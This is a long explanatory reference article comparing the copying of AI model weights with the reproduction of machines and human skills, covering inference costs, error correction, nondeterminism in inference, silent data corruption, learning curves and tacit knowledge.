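# Copying AI skills as software, compared with reproducing physical technologies

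## What is copied when an AI skill is copied

An artificial intelligence (AI) model consists of a very long list of numbers, stored in a file, and a program that does arithmetic with them. The model's abilities, such as translating a letter or finding a fault in code, depend on the values of those numbers. A computer can copy the file just as it copies a photograph, so a skill that took months and a lot of money to produce can be used in many places at once. Machines and human expertise spread differently, because each new tractor takes steel and factory time and each new surgeon takes years of teaching. Economists care about this contrast because it can affect growth, prices and wages, and security specialists care because a thief can copy the file too. How far the contrast holds depends on what the copy contains and what it needs to run.

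### Weights, training and running copies

A neural network, the kind of program behind today's language models, passes its input through many layers of multiplication and addition. Numbers called weights determine how strongly each value counts in the next layer. To translate a sentence from English into French, the program first cuts it into tokens, pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The layers transform these lists, and the last layer produces a score for every token the model can write. The program picks a token with a high score, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the French sentence is complete. The ability to translate lies in a great many weights acting together, and the model's file has no entry pairing "dog" with "chien". It is therefore hard to extract translation from a general model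 and copy it alone, so whoever copies the model also gets its other skills and its faults.

Training sets a model's weights, usually starting from random values. The computer predicts the next token in a passage, compares its prediction with the actual token, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this across an enormous body of text until the weights produce useful output. *Evolving the Productivity Equation* (Farach, Cambon and Spataro, 2025), a paper on whether economists should count AI as a separate factor of production, gives hundreds of billions of weights as a plausible size for a leading model. At two bytes per weight, a common format, 200 billion weights take up 400 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary consumer hard drive.

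Inference is the use of a trained model to produce outputs, and it does not ordinarily change the weights. Training and inference both require compute, or calculation, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is a single addition or multiplication. The developer pays for training once per model, but someone has to pay for inference every time the model is used.

A stored copy of the weights can't translate anything until it is run. To run it, an operator has to load the weights into the memory of suitable chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many multiplications in parallel, and supply the chips with electricity. The running copy also holds temporary data that the stored file lacks, such as the document it is working through, so two running copies of the same weights can be doing different jobs. Switching off a running copy destroys its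 temporary data but leaves the stored file unchanged.

Training a frontier model takes far more hardware than running one copy of it. Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many*, a 2025 essay by the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, estimates that training uses tens of thousands of GPUs and a running copy uses a few dozen. Training frees its chips when it ends, but a copy occupies its GPUs for as long as it works. By these rough figures, about a thousand copies running at once would use as much hardware as the training run did. In *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of automation, training larger models and running more instances therefore compete for the same stock of compute.

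### Rival goods, non-rival goods and the cost of the first copy

Economists already had terms for this kind of good. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, one of the founding papers of modern growth theory, sorts goods by two properties. A good is rival if one person's use of it prevents another's, as with a bicycle, and non-rival if any number of people can use it at once, as with a bread recipe. A good is excludable if its owner can keep others from using it, as a cinema does by turning away people without tickets. Street lighting is non-excludable because a town cannot reserve it for residents who have paid their taxes.

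A good can be non-rival but excludable, like a film on a subscription service. Romer's example of the reverse is a space in a shopping-centre car park, which holds only one car but costs more to police than it is worth. He argues that rivalry depends only on technology, while excludability also depends on the law, and he notes that copyright or encryption can make computer code excludable. Model weights fit this description closely. A company that keeps the file on its own servers and sells access can exclude anyone it likes. It gives up most of that power if it publishes the file as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

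The distinction corresponds to two kinds of cost, first-copy cost and marginal cost. The first-copy cost of a novel is the author's and editor's work on the manuscript, and it stays the same however many people read the book. The marginal cost is the cost of one more unit, in this case the paper, binding and freight for another printed copy. In Romer's industrial example, a firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a computer disk drive, then builds a $10 million factory and hires 100 workers, who make 100,000 drives a year. The firm can double its output with a second factory and another 100 workers, without repeating the design work.

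AI has two marginal costs that are often confused: the cost of storing another copy of the weights, and the cost of completing another task, such as translating a contract. Each task requires inference, which uses chips and power. Romer considered the objection that a design is a physical thing because it has to be stored on paper or on a disk. He replied that copying a design costs a trivial amount compared with creating it, and that his argument doesn't require the copying cost to be exactly zero. His reply also applies to a stored copy of a model, but not to completed tasks, because their cost recurs with every use and can, for a popular model, add up to more than the cost of training.

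### Translation in a person, a device and a model

The same skill, such as translation, can have different carriers, and the carrier determines what somebody has to produce again to get a second unit.

Adding a second human translator means educating a second person. Romer gives a simpler example from arithmetic, where training a second person to add costs as much as training the first. His claim is slightly too strong for translation, because dictionaries and textbooks are non-rival and help every later student, but each student still needs years of practice. A translator also cannot work in two courtrooms at once. Her skill is lost when she dies, although her published translations remain.

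A mechanical translator could be a box with a phrasebook engraved on metal drums. The user sets an English phrase with keys, and gears turn the drums until the French phrase appears in a window. The inventor has to choose the phrases and work out the gearing only once, and any number of workshops can use the drawings. But only a finished device can translate, and each additional one takes more metal and more hours of cutting and assembly. The engraved drums can't be used for anything else.

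Making a second unit of a trained model starts with copying the file, without repeating the training. The copy still needs hardware to run on. The file corresponds to the mechanical device's drawings, and the chips correspond to its drums and gears. Unlike those parts, the chips are general-purpose, so chips that translate in the morning can run a different model in the afternoon. An operator with spare capacity can therefore add a hundred translators without building anything. An operator without spare capacity has to buy or rent more chips, which somebody has to manufacture, and the economics then look much more like those of the mechanical device.

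A human translator's skill and the means of exercising it are in one body, whereas an AI's skill is stored in a non-rival file and exercised on rival hardware. Romer called the ability to add rivalrous because the person who has it cannot be in more than one place or solve many problems at once. A running copy of an AI is under the same kind of limit, because its chips can do only so much calculation in an hour and the capacity one customer uses is unavailable to others.

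### The claim in its strong form

This reference examines the claim that once one system has a skill, any number of systems can have it at almost no cost. Farach and colleagues come close to stating this in full when they write that a developer can deploy a finished model to one user or a million with minimal additional cost. In a table of economic properties, they put the cost of replication at near zero for AI, high for physical capital and infinite for human labour, on the ground that "you can't clone people". The entry for labour is odd, because an employer who wants a second translator needs only another competent person, and the price of that is high but finite. The entry for AI has a more serious problem. Copying the model file costs almost nothing, but each request also requires inference, so serving a million users costs far more than serving one.

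The claim is easier to test in parts:

- Is the copy exact?
- Is it cheap to make?
- Is it cheap to run?
- Is it useful where it arrives?

For older digital goods, the first two questions were nearly the only ones that mattered. *Bundling Information Goods*, an economics paper on pricing, starts by observing that digital copies are indistinguishable from the originals and that people can make and distribute them at almost no cost. Using a copied song file is also easy, because the listener already owns a device that can play it and playing it takes little power. Running a large model takes far more hardware and power, so a copy can be perfect and nearly free to make but still expensive to use. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that exact copying also depends on running the weights on digital hardware.

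An exact copy of a model may not be useful as soon as it is installed, which is the point most easily overlooked in discussions of cost. Suppose a hospital installs a translation model that has served a publishing house well. The weights are identical, but the copy does not come with knowledge of the hospital's own forms and abbreviations, a connection to its patient records system, or someone to answer for a mistranslated dosage.

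### Who has made the claim, and why

The idea predates the AI systems it now describes, and its early versions concerned copies of human minds. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Hanson (1994) imagined "uploads", computer models of particular human brains that behave as the originals did. A copy of an upload could start work at once, without upbringing or professional training. Hanson concluded that uploads could multiply as fast as factories could build brains and bodies for them, if someone financed it, and that wages would fall. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences*, a survey of the field, lists several later studies of the economics of copied minds, including more than one by Hanson.

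Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) calls the uploads "ems", short for emulations. In its scenario, employers train one em for a job and copy it a million times. Each copy needs a blank machine to receive it, and the cost of running an em rises roughly in proportion to its speed. In an interview for Gizmodo's *What Will Life Be Like When Digital Brains Outnumber Humans*, Hanson said competition would push the wage for each type of job to the cost of renting and running the computer, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the work. Making more copies shrinks the training cost per copy towards zero, but each copy still incurs the cost of its computer.

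The philosopher Nick Bostrom extended the claim from brain emulations to artificial intelligence in general. His *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) lists easy copying among several reasons why a machine far more capable than any human would be unlike earlier inventions. "Hardware aside", he writes, another copy of an artificial mind costs close to nothing, so such minds could soon exist in great numbers, though efficiency might instead favour putting all the computing power into one mind. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) includes "duplicability" in a list of ten advantages of digital minds, which AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints. Software, he says, can quickly yield any number of faithful copies "to fill the available hardware base", whereas brains reproduce slowly and every newborn starts out helpless, with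 no memory of what its parents learned. The book uses the claim in an argument about how powerful such systems could become, while *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) uses it in an ethical argument about what humans might owe to mass-produced minds with strong claims to resources and influence.

More recent versions start from models that companies train and sell. In the Epoch AI essay, Erdil and Besiroglu try to explain why an economy of AI workers might grow faster than one of human workers. They argue that AI systems gain from innovation, as human economies do, but also from replication, and they derive a formula in which output more than doubles when compute doubles. They add that a developer can justify spending far more on training one model than anyone could spend on educating one person, because the expense can be spread over any number of copies.

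The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *What fully automated firms will look like*, extends the idea to whole companies, in which copies of the best engineer or manager fill every post that needs one. He is writing about hypothetical systems that can do basically anything a human can, and he supposes that their tacit knowledge, the know-how people acquire by practice and cannot fully write down, would be copied intact. This assumes much of the answer to whether a copy is useful in its new setting. He says that the marginal copy of a first-rate engineer "costs pennies" and, within a few lines, that the limiting factor is compute. Both can be true if the pennies pay for the file and the compute is what the engineer uses at work. Patel gives only 25 per cent odds that his picture roughly describes how such firms will operate.

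## Why digital copies stay exact and analogue copies do not

A 400-gigabyte model file contains 3.2 trillion bits, and an exact copy must get every one right. Wires and disks are imperfect, but each bit can only be 0 or 1, so a circuit can remove a small disturbance before passing the bit on.

### How a circuit restores a signal

Suppose a circuit sends a 1 as +1 volt and a 0 as −1 volt. Electrical noise disturbs the voltage on the way, and a 1 arrives at +0.87 volts. The receiving circuit compares this voltage with zero, registers a 1 because it is positive, and sends out a fresh +1 volt, which removes the error of 0.13 volts. If the next wire adds another error, the next circuit removes it in the same way.

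A machine copying a cassette tape cannot correct errors in this way. The strength of the magnetism on the tape varies with the loudness of the music, and any strength within the range could be correct, so a reading of 0.87 might be a damaged 1 or an accurate 0.87. The machine therefore copies the old hiss along with the music and adds some of its own, a problem engineers call generation loss.

Telephone engineers had the same problem over long distances. Amplifiers called repeaters boosted the fading signal, but they also boosted the noise from all the earlier stretches of line. Goodall, in *Removing the Distance Limitation in Communication* (1948), calculated that a line with 100 links collects 100 times the noise of one link, so every repeater needs 100 times the power to keep the signal equally clear. Telegraph lines already avoided this problem because a telegraph signal is either on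 or off. A telegraph repeater detected which it was and sent a new, clean pulse, so the last repeater's output was as good as the first's. *Statistics of Regenerative Digital Transmission* (1958), a Bell Labs paper, defines the ideal repeater of this kind as one that samples the incoming wave at regular instants and moves each sample to one of a fixed set of levels.

Goodall described a way to convert speech, which varies continuously, into on-off pulses. The equipment measures the sound wave many times a second, rounds each measurement to the nearest of a set of levels, and sends the number of that level in binary. Five bits allow 32 levels and ten bits allow 1,024. The rounding loses some detail, but this happens only once, and the amount lost depends on the spacing of the levels, not on how far the signal travels. Similarly, a developer chooses how many bits to use for each model weight,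 and any finer detail is missing from the original file as well as from its copies.

If the signal has the same levels of +1 and −1, its power, which is its average square, is 1. If each copy adds independent random noise with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution and a standard deviation of 0.1, the noise power of one copy is 0.1 squared, or 0.01. The powers of independent noises add, so after 100 analogue generations the noise power is 100 × 0.01 = 1, equal to the signal's. Someone who waited until then to sort the voltages into 0s and 1s would get about 16 per cent of them wrong.

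A digital copier sorts the voltages into 0s and 1s at every generation, so it makes a mistake only when the noise of a single copy exceeds 1 volt in the wrong direction. That is ten standard deviations, which has a probability of about 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴ per bit. Copying a one-terabyte file (8 × 10¹² bits) 100 times in sequence takes 8 × 10¹⁴ readings. The expected number of errors in the whole chain is about 6 × 10⁻⁹, or one wrong bit in about 160 million such chains.

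This result depends heavily on the margin between the noise and the threshold. Doubling the standard deviation to 0.2 raises the error rate to about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ per bit, or about 2.3 million wrong bits in one copy of the same file.

Real equipment also fails in ways that a bell curve doesn't describe, such as a dying disk or a bug in the software that controls it. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), a paper on how computers keep and lose data, cites a six-month study from 2007 at CERN, the particle physics laboratory. Staff there wrote about 97 petabytes across 3,000 machines and found 128 megabytes permanently corrupted, slightly more than one byte in a billion. At that average rate, an unchecked 400-gigabyte model file would contain about 500 bad bytes.

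### Correcting and detecting errors

The remedy is to send or store extra digits that depend on the data. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), the founding work of information theory, Claude Shannon proved that every noisy channel has a capacity, a maximum rate below which a suitable code can make errors as rare as the sender likes. Repeating a message also makes errors rarer but slows transmission, and Shannon's result means that near-perfect accuracy doesn't require endless repetition.

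He gives the example of a channel that carries 1,000 bits a second and gets one in 100 wrong. Its true rate is 919 bits a second rather than 990, because the receiver doesn't know which bits are wrong. Accuracy therefore takes up only about 8 per cent of the traffic. His proof averaged over a huge collection of random codes to show that good ones must exist, but it didn't supply a practical one.

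Hamming (1950), in *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes*, gave a method for correcting errors automatically. Two computers that Bell Labs had built from 8,900 electrical relays had two or three relay failures a day. The machines detected these failures and stopped, which was safe but wasted computing time on nights and weekends, when nobody was there to restart them. Telegraph operators had long detected errors by sending a word count at the end of a telegram, but Hamming wanted the machine to correct the error as well.

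Hamming's basic tool is the parity check, an extra digit chosen so that a group of digits contains an even number of 1s. If one digit in the group changes, the count becomes odd. A single check reveals an error without locating it, so Hamming used several overlapping groups. In his seven-digit code, positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 hold the message, and positions 1, 2 and 4 hold the checks.

To send the number 12, which is 1100 in binary, the sender puts those four digits in the message positions and fills in the checks to get 0111100. Suppose the fifth digit flips on the way and 0111000 arrives. The receiver repeats the three checks:

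| Positions in the group | Digits received | Number of 1s | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5, 7 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 (odd) | 1 |
| 2, 3, 6, 7 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 (even) | 0 |
| 4, 5, 6, 7 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 (odd) | 1 |

Reading the results from the bottom up gives 101, which is binary for 5. The fifth digit is wrong, and flipping it restores the message. This works because each position belongs to a different combination of groups. Two errors in the same block would lead the receiver to flip the wrong digit, so Hamming added an eighth digit, a parity check on the whole block, which lets the receiver detect a double error but not correct it. Three check digits are a lot for four message digits, but longer blocks need proportionally fewer, and a block of 15 digits needs only four. Memory chips in servers commonly use codes of this family.

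The usual safeguard for a whole file is a checksum, a short number that a program calculates from all the file's bits. The publisher of a model posts the checksum beside the file, and anyone who downloads the model repeats the calculation. Accidental damage has a negligible chance of leaving a well-designed 256-bit checksum unchanged. A mismatch doesn't show which bit is wrong, but the user can download the file again. The check is useful only if somebody runs it. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* cites a 41-month study of 1.53 million disk drives by the storage company NetApp, which recorded more than 400,000 checksum mismatches. The disk controllers missed 30,000 of them, which were found only when a background process reread the disks.

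For a stored file, then, the answer to whether the copy is exact is yes, for anyone who takes ordinary care.

### Hinton's mortal and immortal computers

An exact copy of the file is useful only if different machines run it in the same way. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton points out that computer designers deliberately ensured this. What a digital model has learned therefore survives the loss of any one machine, and Hinton calls such a model immortal. He calls computation mortal when it relies on the peculiarities of one piece of hardware, because the knowledge is lost when that hardware fails.

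An analogue chip can store a weight as the electrical conductance of a tiny component. Applying a voltage to the component produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, and currents that meet on a shared wire add together. A digital chip needs many transistors, switching fully on and off, to do the same calculation. But no two analogue components are quite alike. One that should have a conductance of 0.50 might behave as if it had 0.47. If the chip learns in place, its training can work around such defects, but the resulting settings then suit only that chip.

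Copying an analogue chip's settings to a second chip would transfer corrections for faults the second chip doesn't have. Hinton's alternative is to train the new chip to imitate the old one's outputs. He compares this form of distillation to education and calls it slow and painful. Digital models can be copied without this training, and the copies can pool what they learn by combining changes to their weights.

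According to Hinton, exact copying on digital hardware requires high energy use and precise fabrication. Signal restoration takes power and well-made transistors because it must keep every 0 clearly apart from every 1. If analogue chips saved enough energy, builders might give up exact copying. *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023) makes a case for this trade. It proposes a learning method that might suit analogue and neuromorphic (brain-like) chips, accepts that the result could not naturally be copied to millions of devices, and argues that the energy savings could be substantial. That is a reason to build such chips and measure them, but it does not establish how much energy they would save with a useful model.

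Some also doubt that the trade is necessary. The pseudonymous forum writer the gears to ascension (2023), in *Hinton*, argues that most of the benefit would come from doing the arithmetic where the weights are stored, which avoids a lot of wiring and doesn't require an uncopyable chip. The same writer expects that scanning an analogue chip and then training the copy to imitate the original would work better than imitation alone, though the copy would still be inexact. Another contributor to the discussion doubts that mortal hardware would be widely used unless it were several orders of magnitude cheaper, because its owners could no longer duplicate a trained model.

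An engineer could also keep a digital master file and set every analogue chip from it. Each chip would copy the file imperfectly, but the errors would not accumulate from one chip to the next. This seems the most likely use of analogue chips for a widely sold model, because it keeps most of the benefit of copying. The chips would give slightly different answers, as digital machines also do.

### Same weights, different answers

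Two running copies of one model often give different answers to the same question, usually by design. The program picks each token at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be picked. A setting called temperature controls how likely it is to pick lower-scoring tokens. At temperature zero, the program always picks the highest-scoring token, so repeated runs should match exactly.

In practice, exact copies of a neural network often give different outputs for the same input. The underlying reason is that computers store most of the network's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Rounding makes the order of addition matter. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010.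 *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, added the same eight numbers in thousands of random orders and got 102 different totals.

Thinking Machines traced the variation in the order of addition to the way servers group requests from different users into batches. Each core can do a whole sum by itself when the batch is full, but when a batch is too small to occupy every core, the software may split each sum among several cores and add the pieces, which changes the rounding. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Many engineers had thought the order varied because a GPU's cores work in parallel and finish at unpredictable times. Thinking Machines found this explanation wrong for language models, since running the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one GPU gave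 results that agreed to the last bit.

To measure the effect, the researchers asked Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens and diverged at the next one, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Presumably the two continuations had almost equal scores, so a tiny rounding difference was enough to reverse their order. The model then generated each later token from a slightly different text.

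The researchers then rewrote the software so that it added numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The change made the software slower. In a separate test with a smaller model on one GPU, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first version of the fix and 42 with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) accepts the diagnosis and describes building the method into SGLang, a widely used program for running models. Operators can therefore get exact repetition if they accept slower processing, at least on matching equipment. A different GPU or software version can still produce different results from the same weights.

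Both of the Feynman answers are true, since Queens is part of New York City, and for most purposes such variation is no worse than a person wording something differently from day to day. But it can do harm in reinforcement learning, where a model improves by practising tasks and receiving a score. One program often generates the attempts while another updates the weights, and the two may round differently. The attempts then come from a slightly different model than the one being updated. When Thinking Machines ran such a training job without correcting for the mismatch, the model's scores collapsed partway through. The job ran smoothly with a statistical correction, and also when the two programs produced identical results, bit for bit.

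Operators introduce a larger difference when they quantise a model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory. Going from 16 bits per weight to four shrinks the 400-gigabyte file to about 100 gigabytes, so it fits on fewer chips. Four bits allow only 16 values. If the weights were spread evenly between −1 and +1 and these values were equally spaced, the typical rounding error would be about 0.036. With eight bits, which allow 256 values, it would be about 0.002. Practical methods place the values more cleverly, and errors in some weights matter more than errors in others, so this arithmetic isn't enough to predict how much skill a model loses. Measuring the loss requires running both versions on the same tasks and comparing the scores.

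Quantising a model reduces the precision of its weights, and an operator can copy the resulting file exactly, like any other. Unlike tape hiss, the loss doesn't grow with further copying. But customers who buy access to a model by name may not know which version they are using, and evidence about the full-precision model's skill doesn't automatically apply to the quantised one.

### Processors that make mistakes

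All of these differences arise in hardware that works correctly. But some processors occasionally suffer silent data corruption, which *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) defines as a fault that returns a valid but wrong value without any crash or warning. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of permanent GPU faults in training, lists hidden manufacturing defects, ageing circuits and aggressive voltage settings among the causes.

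The error-correcting codes in memory offer little protection here. They can repair a number that changes in storage, but if the processor calculates 6 × 7 as 43, the memory stores 43 with valid check digits. The errors also don't resemble the single flipped digit in Hamming's example. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) used more than three million hours of simulator time to simulate faults in the circuits of a modern GPU, and found that single-bit flips were a minority of the bit-flip errors.

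*Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* reports that Meta found silent corruption in about one machine in 1,000, and puts the expected frequency in a large training run at one event every week or two. Ordinary breakdowns are far more common. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. An operator can see that a run has been interrupted and go back to the last saved version of the weights, but may not know that silent corruption has occurred.

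The consequences depend on when the fault occurs. During inference, a faulty processor can corrupt the answers of the copy running on it, but the stored file stays intact and the operator can move the work to other hardware. During training, each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so one wrong value can affect everything after it. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026), which studied the effect on a single GPU, found that faults starting in one place can significantly damage training. If the damaged weights become the finished model, every copy will include the damage, and its checksum will still match the original's.

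Engineers can check the arithmetic itself by building checksums into matrix multiplication, comparing the total of the results with a total they calculate separately. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* explains that this is hard to do in training because the multiplication software often belongs to the chip vendor, which doesn't let others modify it, and because rounding in the 16-bit formats now in use can obscure the errors the check is meant to detect.

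*Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) describes a different approach, which Meta uses on its AMD GPUs. Meta's software repeats a training step and compares checksums of the two results. If the checksums differ, the software runs the same work on every GPU in the machine and compares the results in pairs. The faulty GPU is the one whose result differs from all the others, and the software takes the whole machine out of service. Meta runs the same test on new machines before they join a training run, and it catches more than twice as much silent corruption as the vendor's diagnostic tool.

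## How physical technologies and human skills are reproduced

When Meta takes a faulty GPU out of service, an operator can quickly copy the model's weights to another machine. Replacing the GPU means manufacturing another one, which takes a silicon wafer, a factory full of precise equipment, a lot of electricity and people who know how to run the production line. Most machines are easier to make than a GPU, but each new one also takes materials, equipment, energy and skilled people.

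### What another unit demands

A company with finished drawings for a water pump still needs a foundry to melt iron for each casing, a lathe to cut each shaft, and a worker to assemble each pump and test it for leaks. The lathe's cutting tool also gets blunter with every shaft it cuts.

No two of these pumps are identical. If a shaft is meant to be 20 millimetres thick, the lathe might cut one at 20.004 and the next at 19.997. Engineers therefore specify a tolerance, the range of sizes that will still fit and turn properly, and inspectors reject any shaft outside it. A narrower tolerance costs more because it requires better machines and slower cutting, and more shafts fail inspection.

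Manufacturers avoid generation loss by measuring every part against the same fixed standard. If a machinist instead copied each shaft from the previous one, with a typical random error of 0.005 millimetres per copy, the 100th copy would typically differ from the original by 0.05 millimetres. Measuring against a standard keeps a factory's errors small indefinitely, but it can't remove them as a digital circuit does.

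### Wright's law

Factories do get cheaper with practice. In 1936 T. P. Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published a study of how the cost of an aeroplane fell as a factory built more of them. Labour cost fell by about 20 per cent each time the number built doubled. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, who study whether production causes such falls, describe the relationship as a power function of cumulative output. Economists call it Wright's law:

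C(n) = C(1) × n^(log₂(1 − r))

C(1) is the cost of the first unit, C(n) is the cost of the nth, and r is the learning rate, the fraction by which cost falls with each doubling. If r is 20 per cent, the exponent is log₂(0.8), or about −0.322. The thousandth unit then costs about 11 per cent as much as the first, since 1,000 to the power −0.322 is 0.108.

| Unit | Cost compared with the first |
|---|---|
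| 1st | 100% |
| 2nd | 80% |
| 4th | 64% |
| 10th | 48% |
| 100th | 23% |
| 1,000th | 11% |
| 1,000,000th | 1.2% |

If the first aeroplane takes 100,000 hours of labour, the thousandth takes about 10,800. All thousand together take as much labour as 159 aeroplanes would at the original rate. The savings come more slowly as production continues, because each halving of the labour per aeroplane requires about 8.6 times as much cumulative output.

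The 20 per cent rate became a rule of thumb for aircraft. RAND's *An Airframe Production Function* examines its reliability under two names, the "Eighty Per Cent Curve" and the "Minus One-third Curve", the second because the curve's exponent, −0.322, is close to −1/3. Wright's original hypothesis was about the average labour cost of all the aeroplanes built so far, according to *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*. If that average falls by 20 per cent with each doubling, the labour cost of the thousandth aeroplane is only about 7 per cent of the first's. The version that applies the formula to each unit separately is usually named after J. R. Crawford, who published it in 1947. Defence analysts adopted both methods and still routinely use learning curves to estimate manufacturing costs, according to Ahern and Ritschel (2025).

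It is less clear why costs fall. *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* (Thompson, 2012) notes that Wright was careful not to call his result a learning curve and offered three explanations for it. Workers get quicker with practice, a long production run justifies better tools, and engineers elsewhere keep inventing things in the meantime. The distinction matters to governments because, as Lafond and colleagues observe, advocates of public support for an industry often treat the law as causal, arguing that extra production will lower the industry's costs until it can compete. But if output has grown steadily for decades, costs that simply fell over time would produce much the same curve, and the data alone can't separate the two explanations.

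Solar modules are the best-known modern example of a technology that gets cheaper as more of it is made. Since the mid-1970s their price has fallen by roughly a fifth to a quarter with each doubling of cumulative production, from around $100 per watt in today's money to well under 50 cents. This took about half a century and a worldwide industry, and each module still needs its own glass, silicon and aluminium. For a model file, nearly all of the fall in cost comes between the first copy and the second, and later copies are no cheaper.

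### The laser that nobody could build from the instructions

A company that has the drawings and the materials may still be unable to make the product. In the classic study of this problem, *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) followed British physicists trying to build a new kind of laser. A gas laser works by passing electricity through a gas. At low pressure the current spreads evenly, but at atmospheric pressure it tends to collapse into a spark, which stops the laser from working. The transversely excited atmospheric (TEA) laser avoids this by using electrical pulses too short for a spark to form, and by sending them across the beam's path, which keeps the voltage manageable.

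A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, first got the TEA laser working in 1968 and announced it in 1970. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories, two in government and five in universities, that had built one or were trying to. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and much of it was already standard in laser laboratories. Someone who had built a TEA laser before could put together the simpler type in a few days. The physicists in the British laboratories were competent and had suitable equipment and a growing literature to read.

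Nobody Collins spoke to had managed to build the laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, though several had tried. Every laboratory that succeeded had been in contact with one that already knew how, through visits, telephone calls or a transfer of staff. In four of the 12 links Collins traced between laboratories, someone moved for a long period. Visitors often went home, failed to build the laser and telephoned again.

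One of the missing details was the length of a wire. The circuit diagram was correct but didn't show distances. In the Physics Today interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins explains that physicists working from the diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench and ran a lead up to the top electrode. The laser wouldn't work because the long lead had too much inductance, which resists sudden changes in current. A physicist who had visited a working laboratory would build a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

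Instructions could also be too strict. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. A laboratory that tried to meet this standard could not overcome the difficulties. Another British group had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both groups' lasers worked. Collins estimates that sharing this information could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

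Secrecy explains some of these failures. The universities were competing, and one scientist told Collins: "I've always told the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth." A member of Origin said that a published article always contained enough to prove the author had done the work but never enough for anyone else to do it. Knowledge that people withhold on purpose is not tacit in any deep sense. But secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because the experts themselves did not fully understand the device. One had four conflicting theories of how it worked. Another British group built what it took to be an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run and gave up without finding out why.

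*Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, quotes the sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, who define tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". Some of this knowledge is easy to write down once someone discovers it. For example, one sentence was enough to pass on the discovery that the laser's lead had to be short. Collins makes the stronger claim that all knowledge rests partly on rules that may be impossible to write down even in principle. The laser is better evidence for the weaker claim that a new technology depends on many details that nobody has yet written down, often because nobody knows which of them matter.

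Trained models are an odd case under this definition. Spinardi and MacKenzie give computer files as an example of how explicit knowledge is passed on, and hold that tacit knowledge can't be passed on effectively this way. Nobody has formulated the rules a neural network uses to translate a sentence, yet the skill is stored in a computer file. Copying the file transfers the skill without anyone having to understand it, but the file doesn't contain the engineers' know-how about which data to use and what to do when training goes wrong.

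### Could people forget how to make something?

A skill that exists only in people disappears when they retire or die without teaching anyone else. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that if design work stopped and no new generation learned it from the old, nuclear weapons would in an important but qualified sense have been uninvented. The physics would remain in textbooks, but making the weapons again would be more like inventing them than copying them.

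In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi examine countries that tried to copy an existing design. A spy gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of an American bomb in 1945, but Soviet scientists still took four years to reproduce it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to create it. Britain also took longer than the Americans, though several of its scientists had worked on the American project. The delays can't be attributed to a lack of tacit knowledge alone because, as Mackenzie and Spinardi acknowledge, the Soviet Union also had to build an entire industry in a country devastated by war. Their interviews with American designers are more direct evidence of the role of tacit knowledge. The designers insisted that their elaborate computer simulations didn't replace human judgement, and only a few dozen people in the United States had the full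 experience.

Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, accepts much of this but expects a smaller effect. He thinks a lack of tacit knowledge would probably not stop a determined programme, though it would cause more early failures, raise costs and lengthen the work. He also argues that the amount of tacit knowledge a task requires changes over time. The polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method of copying DNA, once depended on a technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory. Manufacturers later built the procedure into a machine, and users now need only learn to operate it. Mackenzie and Spinardi concede that nothing they found rules out a crude weapon built fairly quickly by people willing to take short cuts.

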